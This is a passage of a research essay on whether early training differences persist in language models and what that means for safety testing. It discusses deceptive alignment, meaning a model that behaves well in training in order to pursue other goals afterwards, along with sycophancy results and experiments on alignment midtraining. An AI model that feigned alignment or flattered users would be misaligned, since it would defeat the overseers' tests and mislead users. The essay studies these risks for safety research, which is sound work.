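If early differences last, developers can test a half-trained model, while it is still less capable, and expect the results to hold for the finished one. An early correction could also be permanent. But two companies following almost the same recipe might get models with different goals. If early differences fade, results should carry over more easily from one company to another, but a model that passed an early test could still change later.

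Some arguments about the risk of deception depend on this question. A deceptively aligned model would behave well during training only as a means of pursuing other goals afterwards. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that this is very unlikely if a model understands the goal its designers intend before it becomes strongly goal-directed. This argument depends on the order of development having a lasting effect. If later training can replace whatever goals the model formed first, the order matters less, whether it was safe or dangerous.

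Several findings support strong path dependence. Image classifiers settle early into one of many basins, and the seed affects which grammar rule a small transformer learns and how much a fine-tuned BERT relies on shared words. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the effect because a model generates its own training examples, so an early habit can lead to more examples in which that habit is rewarded. However, the video model's shortcut appeared at almost the same step in both seeds, so reinforcement learning does not always amplify small differences.

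On the other side, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with a model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained it on documents about aligned or misaligned AI, then put it through an imitation of the company's usual later training. In situations unlike those documents, further reinforcement learning affected the model's alignment more than the documents did. On tests where it acted as an agent, the model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen the documents. Pythia's temporary preference for the wrong name also shows that a strong, consistent early tendency can vanish.

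The sycophancy results show path dependence, but it arises too late for early tests to be useful. The questions on which a model yields depended heavily on its route through post-training but only slightly on its state during pretraining. A developer who wants to know where a released model is vulnerable therefore has to test it again after each stage.

Correcting a model as early as possible isn't always best either. Sam and colleagues varied when their safety measures began during pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the safest pretrained models were those where the measures began after 20% or 60% of training. Starting at the beginning of training worked best with a generation method that discards continuations the model itself flags as harmful. A later start also meant less safety material, so the runs differed in more than timing.

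None of these studies tests the effect of the order of development, which Wheaton considers decisive. Researchers could train two groups of models, one that learns to understand the intended goal before becoming strongly goal-directed and one that becomes strongly goal-directed first, and then give both groups the same further training. If the groups still behaved differently in situations where the intended goal and its alternatives call for different actions, the order would have had a lasting effect.
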